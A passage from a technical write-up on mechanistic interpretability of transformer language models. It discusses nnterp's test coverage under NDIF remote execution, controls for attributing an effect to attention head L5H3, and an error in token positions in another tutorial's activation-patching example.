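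Not all the tests run every time. nnterp tests attention probabilities only if the user has turned on access to them. Setting `allow_dispatch=False`, which stops nnterp from loading the weights straight away, skips some of the others. According to NDIF's *Documentation*, `remote=True` applies this setting automatically, so researchers who use a large model on NDIF's servers get fewer checks than those with a small model on a laptop. They can partly make up for this by testing a toy model of the same class on their own machine:

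```
python -m nnterp run_tests --class-names "LlamaForCausalLM"
```

This is also useful after an update, and nnterp displays a warning if nobody has tested it with the installed versions of nnsight and Transformers. NDIF says that a model that loads successfully is "probably working correctly", even if its architecture is untested. That seems reasonable for nnterp's own accessors, such as `layers_output[5]`. But nnterp has no accessor for queries, so its tests don't check whether columns 192 to 255 are the right ones.

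### The right tensor and the right role

The six checks show that the 64 numbers at each token are L5H3's query. The query can pass all six whatever the head does, so they don't show that the head attends to, say, an earlier mention of the same name.

We can't answer either question from the size of an effect alone. Zeroing almost any large part of a model damages its predictions, so a mistaken selection can look important. Wang and colleagues selected the three Name Movers correctly, yet removing them barely changed the result because other heads compensated. A useful control is to repeat the experiment on each of the other eleven heads in the layer. If most of them have the same effect, the result isn't specific to L5H3.

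The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* has an example in which the selected location does not match its description. The prompt is "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", and the expected next word is "Hart". The tutorial replaces the residual stream at layer 6, position 5, with one from another run. The model then assigns a higher probability to "Carroll" than to "Hart", which falls to rank 1,920. The tutorial concludes that this position held information about the last name.

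It then describes position 5 as the first "Alex", position 6 as the last name and position 11 as the second "Alex". These can't all be right, because six tokens separate the two occurrences of "Alex". If the second is at 11, the first is at 4 and "Hart" is at 5. The first "Alex" also can't contain information about the last name, which comes after it. The patch was therefore applied to the right token, but anyone using the list to find "Hart" would patch the full stop after it.

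Even with the correct label, the patch shows only that information about the last name passes through that position at layer 6. It replaces everything stored there, so it doesn't show which heads wrote the name or which ones read it later.

To test a component's supposed role, a researcher has to predict what it will do on new prompts. If L5H3 uses its query at the second "Alex" to find an earlier mention of the same name, replacing that query with one from a prompt about "Mary" should reduce the head's attention to the first "Alex". If the prompt mentions both names, the attention should move to "Mary". Replacing the query with one from another prompt about "Alex", with the names at the same positions, should change little. The first two predictions would fail for a head that attends to a fixed position, even though its query had passed all six checks.
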